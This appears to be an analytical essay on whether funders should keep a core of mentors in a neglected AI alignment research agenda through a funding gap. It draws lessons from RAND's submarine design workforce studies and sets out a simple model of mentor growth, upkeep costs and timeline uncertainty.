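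The mix of people in the core also mattered. Nearly half of Electric Boat's designers and about 65% of its engineering support staff were over 50. If the yard kept only its most experienced people, many might retire before the new design began. RAND advised the yards to keep people from every skill group and a range of ages, so that some of the younger ones would be ready to lead when the older ones left.

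### Britain's Astute class

Britain had already let much of its submarine design workforce go. It paid too little attention to keeping its designers between finishing the Vanguard program in the late 1980s and starting the Astute program in 1992. From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, the Ministry of Defence also let its own design experts go, mainly because it wanted private companies to take over responsibility for design.

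The cost of designing the Astute class of submarines grew by 112% and the schedule by 84%. By 2005 the wider program to design and build them was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005) recommended in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* that Britain keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen whenever demand was low.

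RAND thought the loss of expertise played an important part in the overruns, but it acknowledged several causes and didn't estimate how much each contributed. Separately, private companies took over responsibility at about the same time. The builders also started construction before the detailed drawings were far enough along, and at one point had to stop and wait for them. A shortage of experienced designers may be part of the reason, but starting too early was also a management decision.

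Astute's overruns don't measure the effect of the gap, because a submarine design can overrun badly even when designers are kept at work. The design cost of the American Seawolf class grew by 212% and its schedule by 107%, both more than Astute's, although the United States had never let its submarine designers disperse. The Navy had split Seawolf's design between two shipyards, which added to the costs and delays. The later Virginia class exceeded its design cost and schedule by only 12% each.

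The Astute programme is better evidence that the customer needs experts too. A navy has to judge whether a design is safe and worth the money, and it can't rely entirely on the company selling it. RAND recommended that the US Navy spend an extra $30 million to $35 million a year to keep submarine designers at its Carderock research centre, unless it adopted the 20-year plan. A funder returning to a neglected research agenda would similarly need someone who could tell good proposals from bad ones.

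The American shipbuilder Electric Boat eventually provided staff and services to help the British shipyard at Barrow finish its drawings. It could do so because the Americans had kept their designers.

### The Columbia class

The US Navy began work on its next missile submarine, now called the Columbia class, much earlier than in RAND's base case. *Decisions Facing US Navy for the Future of the Columbia Class Submarine* (Mortlock and Field, 2026) dates the start of the concept phase to July 2008, slightly before the 2009 start RAND had recommended for a 20-year design.

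RAND's advice may not have been the reason for the early start. Mortlock and Field trace the decision to replace the Ohio class to a 2006 agreement between President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, about the missiles that both countries' next submarines would carry. It is also unclear how many designers the early start kept busy, because concept teams are often small. The Navy didn't award Electric Boat the main design contract until December 2012.

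The early start gave the program some spare time. In February 2012, a budget plan moved construction of the first submarine from 2019 to 2021, which used up all the slack in the changeover from the Ohio class.

According to Mortlock and Field, the first submarine was under construction in early 2022, and delays were already threatening the Navy's plan to finish it by 2030 and have it on patrol by 2031. The program had problems with requirements, software, funding, industrial capacity and quality control at shipyards and manufacturers. A larger core of designers might have helped with some of these, but it couldn't have restored the two years lost for budget reasons or given suppliers more capacity.

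The Columbia program isn't a good test of RAND's model, because the Navy started early, as RAND had advised. The schedule still ended up tight, but nobody can say how much later the submarine would have been if the design had started in 2014 with a depleted workforce.

### Where research differs

RAND could estimate the workload of the next submarine from the last one, and it considered errors of up to 30% in either direction. Nobody can estimate the hours needed to solve an open research problem nearly that well. The problem might take ten times as long as expected, or have no solution. Without a workload estimate there is no obvious peak, so a rule such as "keep half the peak workforce" means little. Anyone applying the model to alignment would first have to decide how many researchers the agenda could use.

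The end of the gap is also much harder to predict for an alignment agenda. Submarines wear out, so the Navy could be fairly sure it would need a new design within about a decade. A neglected agenda might be wanted again in two years or never. A funder can still work out what keeping a core group costs each year but, unlike the Navy, can't compare the total with the cost of doing nothing.

The model also assumes that two people at 50% productivity accomplish as much as one at 100%. This is reasonable for producing drawings, but not for alignment research if Soares is right that its researchers don't "stack". For research, the delay in the simplified run matters more than the extra cost, because a result that arrives after people needed it may be worth nothing, whereas a submarine that arrives three years late is still useful.

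In one respect, a research core's skills are easier to maintain than those of submarine designers. Theorists can work on their agenda's actual problems while it is out of favour, but designers can't do their real job until a customer orders a submarine. The theorists' work may even shorten the gap, as the work of Hinton's group probably did for neural networks.

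## How large a core and how many trainees must be kept: a worked calculation

Even without an estimate of the workload, a funder can work out how fast an agenda's mentors could multiply. The model below is new and deliberately simple. Nobody has tested it against a real agenda, and its inputs are illustrations. It has five quantities:

- *M* is the number of mentors.
- *n* is the number of new trainees each mentor can start per year.
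- *p* is the retention share, which here means the fraction of trainees who go on to mentor in the same agenda.
- *L* is the number of years between starting as a trainee and starting to mentor.
- *a* is attrition, the fraction of mentors who leave each year.

### Keeping the number of mentors steady

If *a* × *M* mentors leave each year, the agenda needs that many new ones. Only a fraction *p* of trainees get that far, so:

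*Entrants needed each year = a × M ÷ p*

An agenda with 10 mentors and 10% annual attrition loses one mentor a year. With a retention share of 30%, replacing that mentor takes about 3.3 new trainees a year, or about one per mentor every three years. If each mentor can start two trainees a year, the agenda could take in 20, so replacing mentors uses only a sixth of its capacity. If training takes three years, about ten people are in training at any time, or fewer if some drop out early.

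Ten mentors is a realistic size, since agent foundations probably has between 5 and 20. Three years is fast, because a typical MATS fellow without a doctorate may need two or three years just to become independent. The retention share is the weakest input because nobody has measured it for any alignment agenda.

American engineering departments give a rough idea of how low retention can be. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports that many disciplines averaged between 5 and 10 candidates for each post between 2006 and 2021, which implies a 10% to 20% chance of getting one. Environmental engineering had 17.3. A shortage of posts probably explains most of these low odds. An agenda that is out of favour also has few posts, so it could retain well below 30% of its trainees even if they are excellent. That share might rise once money returned.

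The formula can also be used to find the share of trainees who must become mentors to keep the number of mentors steady. Agent foundations takes in perhaps 10 to 25 trainees a year. With 10 mentors and 10 trainees a year, one trainee in ten would have to become a mentor. In the worst combination of those ranges, 20 mentors and 10 trainees, it would be one in five. So the agenda may already be recruiting enough people to sustain itself, provided they can find a way to stay.

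### After the decision to expand

Suppose a funder now wants the agenda to grow, and every mentor starts taking two trainees a year instead of one every three years. The change in the number of mentors each year is:

*p × n × M(t − L) − a × M(t)*

*M(t)* is the number of mentors *t* years after the decision, and *M(t − L)* is the number *L* years earlier. The first term uses the earlier number because today's new mentors were trained by the people mentoring then.

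The number of mentors stays the same for the first three years. Intake jumps from 3.3 trainees a year to 20, but everyone who becomes a mentor in this period started before the decision, and there are just enough of them to replace the mentors who leave. From the fourth year, the larger cohorts produce six new mentors a year. The agenda reaches 20 mentors after about 5.2 years, 23 after six and 44 after nine.

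Growth then settles at a steady rate *r*, which solves:

*r + a = p × n × e^(−rL)*

If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate *r*, there were *e^(−rL)* times as many *L* years ago. Here *r* is about 0.215, so three years ago there were 52% as many mentors as now. The people they trained then add new mentors equal to 31.5% of the current number each year, and attrition removes 10%. The difference of 21.5% compounds to 24% a year, which doubles the number of mentors about every 3.2 years.

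With a core of 3 mentors instead of 10, every number falls to three-tenths of its value. Maintaining the core takes one trainee a year, and the agenda has about 7 mentors six years after the decision and 13 after nine. It needs nearly eight years to reach the 10 mentors that the larger core started with.

Small cores are also more exposed to bad luck, which the formulas leave out. If each mentor has a 10% chance of leaving in any year and nobody replaces them, a core of three has a 37% chance of losing at least two members within five years, while a core of ten has a 6% chance of losing seven or more. Training one person a year helps, but at 30% retention there is a 17% chance that none of five successive trainees becomes a mentor.

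Suppose the funder saves money by keeping the mentors but taking on no new trainees for five years. Trainees who had already started replace departing mentors for the first three years, and there are still eight mentors when the agenda comes back into demand, so little seems to have gone wrong. But for the next three years nobody is ready to replace those who leave, and the number falls to six. Six years after the decision to rebuild, there are 15 mentors instead of 23, in exchange for saving the cost of training about 17 people.

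### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one input at a time. Every row starts with ten mentors.

| Inputs | Entrants a year for upkeep | Years until 20 mentors | Mentors after six years | Long-run doubling time, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.3 | 5.2 | 23 | 3.2 |
| Five years to become a mentor, not three | 3.3 | 7.2 | 15 | 4.2 |
| 15% of trainees become mentors, not 30% | 6.7 | 8.5 | 15 | 6.1 |
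| Each mentor starts one trainee a year, not two | 3.3 | 8.5 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Each mentor starts four trainees a year | 3.3 | 4.0 | 39 | 2.1 |
| 20% of mentors leave each year, not 10% | 6.7 | 6.4 | 19 | 4.2 |

Halving retention slows growth as much as halving the number of trainees per mentor, because the two affect growth only through their product, *p* × *n*. But halving retention also doubles the number of trainees needed to replace mentors who leave. If mentors take on twice as many trainees but teach them less well, so that each is half as likely to become a mentor, growth doesn't change. The agenda can't grow if *p* × *n* falls to the attrition rate, *a*. With two trainees per mentor and 10% attrition, that happens when one trainee in twenty becomes a mentor.

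If AI agents let each mentor handle four new trainees a year, the agenda reaches 20 mentors about 15 months sooner. The gain is large by the sixth year, but no extra mentors appear in the first three years unless *L* is shorter.

Lateral hires do help before *L* has passed. Suppose five former mentors return on the day of the decision and can supervise immediately. The agenda then has 20 mentors after 3.9 years and 32 after six. If they need a year to catch up, it reaches 20 after 4.2 years. But if the funder had kept nobody, the agenda would have only nine mentors six years after those five returned. Former mentors therefore work best as an addition to a core, and a plan that uses them to replace one also has to assume that five will come back.

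### When the warning time is shorter than the training time

In the first *L* years of rebuilding, the agenda's work depends entirely on the mentors it kept, the trainees already under way, and lateral hires. If the results are due within that time, recruiting newcomers adds no mentors. With two years' warning, an agenda still has only the number of mentors it kept, whether that was three or ten.

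Newcomers could even make things worse. A mentor who takes on two trainees a year does less research, and that time is lost if the deadline comes before the trainees make up for it. Trainees in an experimental agenda might do so within months by running experiments, but those in a theoretical one probably wouldn't, and their mentors might do better to turn them away.

The deadline for finding mentors is also earlier than the deadline for results. If the research takes five years, eight years' warning leaves only three for rebuilding. For a slow agenda, even a long warning may leave no more time than training requires.

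### Compared with the growth of the field

By one 2025 count, about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, and their number has grown by 21% a year since 2010. At that rate a workforce doubles in about 3.6 years, slightly slower than the 3.2 years in the example, which assumes 24% growth. The field grew this fast while interest and funding were rising, and partly by hiring experienced people from elsewhere. Growing 24% a year through training alone would be a very good result for an agenda, so the example's inputs are more likely to be optimistic than pessimistic.

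The comparison has some serious problems, though. The count includes all staff, not just mentors, and covers only organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics and Chinese groups. One researcher at a listed university centre put its technical staff at about 18, against 10 in the count. The count also assigns each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, is listed with 30 safety staff in every year, although it can't have had nearly that many at the start. This inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower than it was.

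The growth of the whole field is also a poor guide to any one agenda. The list includes only three active organisations in agent foundations, with eight staff between them. Most of the growth happened elsewhere, even allowing for the independent researchers the list leaves out.

### Why the direction of the surprise matters

A funder who dropped an agenda because timelines looked short will have time to rebuild it if they turn out to be longer. With eight years left instead of two, a core of three mentors can grow to about ten, and a core of ten can grow to 35. If timelines instead shorten from 15 years to two, there is no time to rebuild, and an agenda with three mentors will still have about three at the end.

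This suggests keeping a larger core for agendas whose value rises when time is short, unless engineers from other fields can do the work after a few weeks. A smaller core is easier to defend for an agenda that funders dropped because of short timelines, but it still has to be large enough to keep working if a few people leave.

The asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because timelines can lengthen without anyone noticing that there is time to rebuild. If forecasters said every year for eight years that powerful AI was two years away, there would have been ample time to train mentors, but the forecast would never have been longer than two years. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI behaved much like this for most of the year to July 2026. A funder who waits for the median to be comfortably far away may never restart. Taking on a few trainees every year avoids having to identify the right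 moment.

The asymmetry also doesn't apply when demand returns for reasons unrelated to timelines. For example, if the favoured approach to alignment fails a year before a company plans to deploy a much stronger model, researchers working on other approaches have one year's warning.

### When upkeep is worth the money

A simple rule compares the cost of the core with what it is expected to save. It is worth paying for if:

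*cost of the core over the gap < chance that the agenda will be needed × years saved × value of each year saved*

Suppose a mentor costs $150,000 a year and a trainee $80,000. In the example, maintaining the core takes about one trainee per mentor, so keeping each mentor and the matching trainee costs $230,000 a year. Keeping ten mentors instead of three costs an extra $1.6 million a year, or about $8 million over a five-year gap. The larger core reaches 20 mentors after 5.2 years and the smaller one after 11, a saving of 5.8 years.

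If there is a 20% chance that the agenda will be needed, the extra $8 million saves an expected 1.2 years or so. The larger core is then worth it if having the agenda at full strength a year sooner is worth at least $7 million, or $28 million if the chance is only 5%. Funders rarely put a price on such a year, but one who would gladly spend $7 million a year on the agenda once it was needed presumably values a year of it at $7 million or more.

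The first few mentors save the most time per dollar. Going from 10 mentors to 17 costs the same as going from 3 to 10 but saves only 1.9 years instead of 5.8, so at the same odds each year saved has to be worth over $21 million to justify the expense. If no core is kept, the agenda can regrow only if somebody comes back to it.

Two adjustments to the cost of keeping a core could easily matter more than the salaries. The calculation should subtract the value of the research the core does during the gap, and add the value of the work its mentors might otherwise do on an agenda that people need now. For a mentor who could switch easily, the second adjustment may be larger.

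The rule also assumes that each year saved is worth the same, which is false when there is a hard deadline. If the results are useless after a certain date, reaching 20 mentors after that date is worth nothing. The funder should then estimate the value of what ten mentors could produce by the deadline that three couldn't, and multiply it by the chance of needing it.

### Early work and late work

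Philosophers concerned with existential risk were debating when to do such work long before the recent swings in forecasts, and in 2014 Toby Ord set out the main considerations. Work done far in advance is "nearsighted", because people can't yet see which problems will matter or how best to approach them, so specific research is better done late. But some work is worth more when done early, including choosing a direction, acquiring skills and recruiting people who will later recruit others. Research that must be done in a long sequence of steps may also need an early start, though Ord was less sure how early.

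Training mentors is the kind of work that Ord argues should come early, since it increases how much research people can do later. But a mentor trained in one agenda is more specialised than money or political influence, and may have learned the wrong thing. Ord's argument therefore supports keeping a core most strongly when its members learn skills they could use elsewhere.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) added a reason to do more direct research early. If human-level AI arrives soon, only the people working now can prepare for it, whereas many others will have a chance to prepare if it arrives later. He compared a "soon" scenario, in which it arrives within 20 years, with a "later" one, in which it arrives in the 50 years after that.

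His first model assumes that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. Each doubling of the work then adds the same amount, and one more year of research adds ten times as much to a problem that will get 100 researcher-years as to one that will get 1,000. The value of a little extra work on the soon scenario, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt took the median of his colleagues' estimates for each:

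- The soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely.
- Present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it.
- It would receive a tenth as much work in total, which makes extra work 10 times as valuable.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable.

His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the effort now makes it 1% larger permanently. This model favoured the later scenario by about 1.5 to 1. He thought the truth probably lay between the two models, and his colleagues' estimates differed enough that switching from one person's to another's could reverse the conclusion. A core grows much as the second model assumes, because starting with three-tenths as many mentors means having three-tenths as many at every later date.

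The estimated ratio of 0.22 gives the soon scenario about an 18% chance, assuming AI arrives in one of the two periods. A funder who planned only for the most likely scenario in 2015 would have prepared for AI arriving after 2035. But by October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030.

### The case for betting on the likeliest scenario

Some researchers still think most effort should go to one scenario, now the one with short timelines. A commenter on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* put a 25% chance on AI research being fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter argued that short timelines are riskier, more neglected, and easier to plan for because the world would resemble the present one. The commenter also expects work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if timelines turn out long than work aimed at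 long timelines would be if they turn out short. If so, a funder who puts everyone on urgent problems and turns out to be wrong about timelines will still have a large, experienced workforce to redeploy.

Scale also matters, because an agenda may need several people who understand each other's work before it makes any progress. If a funder divides 20 mentors evenly among ten agendas, each agenda gets two, which may be too few to continue if one resigns.

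*How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* uses a simple model in which a planner divides a fixed amount of effort among several scenarios, only one of which will happen. The benefit is the square root of the effort devoted to the scenario that happens, so four times the effort gives twice the benefit. Favouring the likely scenarios beats an even split if the planner knows the probabilities, but an even split is best if the planner's estimates are pure noise. If each scenario needs some minimum effort, the planner has to concentrate on fewer of them.

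A two-scenario case shows how little hedging this can require. Suppose one scenario has an 80% chance and the other 20%:

| Effort for the less likely scenario | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.800 |
| 6% | 0.825 |
| 20% | 0.805 |
| 50% | 0.707 |

The best choice gives the less likely scenario about 6% of the effort. Giving it nothing does better than an even split and almost as well as dividing effort in proportion to the odds. If benefits instead rise with the logarithm of effort, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the best share matches the scenario's 20% probability, and giving either scenario nothing is the worst possible choice. In a field of 600 people, those shares would be about 35 and 120 people, divided among all the agendas that matter mainly in the less likely scenario. The right number depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody has measured for alignment research.

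In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord rejects planning for a single scenario. He cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that gives AI as capable as top human experts a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, a 35% chance during the next and a 37% chance later. Acting as if arrival in any one of these periods were certain would mean preparing for an outcome that Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

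Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, which he repeated in an August interview with Robert Wiblin. He put the chance that it would arrive within five years at one in five, so a five-year project, such as training a student until they can mentor, keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. He thinks people working on AI risk probably underrate such projects. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast, in which a superhuman AI researcher probably arrives during 2027, would discount them much more.

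The case for concentration depends most on the claim that urgent work transfers well, which is only partly right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) agrees that people who work on urgent problems could move to others if there turns out to be more time, but adds that delaying some of the preparation for long timelines has drawbacks. In the model above, the people who move are lateral hires. They may be plentiful for an experimental agenda, but in agent foundations the remaining mentors would still need to teach them.

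A core may produce something useful even if timelines are short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AI researchers could take up an incomplete agenda, and that without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Mentors therefore have reason to write down their unsolved problems and failed approaches during the gap. Those notes would also help human newcomers if the AI researchers arrived later than expected.

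Forethought also suggests that people and money are most useful on different timelines. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may do most to reduce the risk of an AI takeover if they assume short timelines, because there will be no time to train anyone else. Money is more useful on somewhat longer timelines, which leave time to start organisations and train researchers. On this view, a funder should pay to maintain the agenda while the best mentors work on urgent problems, but an agenda can't keep a core if all its mentors have left. A sensible compromise would be to let mentors whose skills transfer easily move to the urgent work, and to keep those who know things nobody else could teach.
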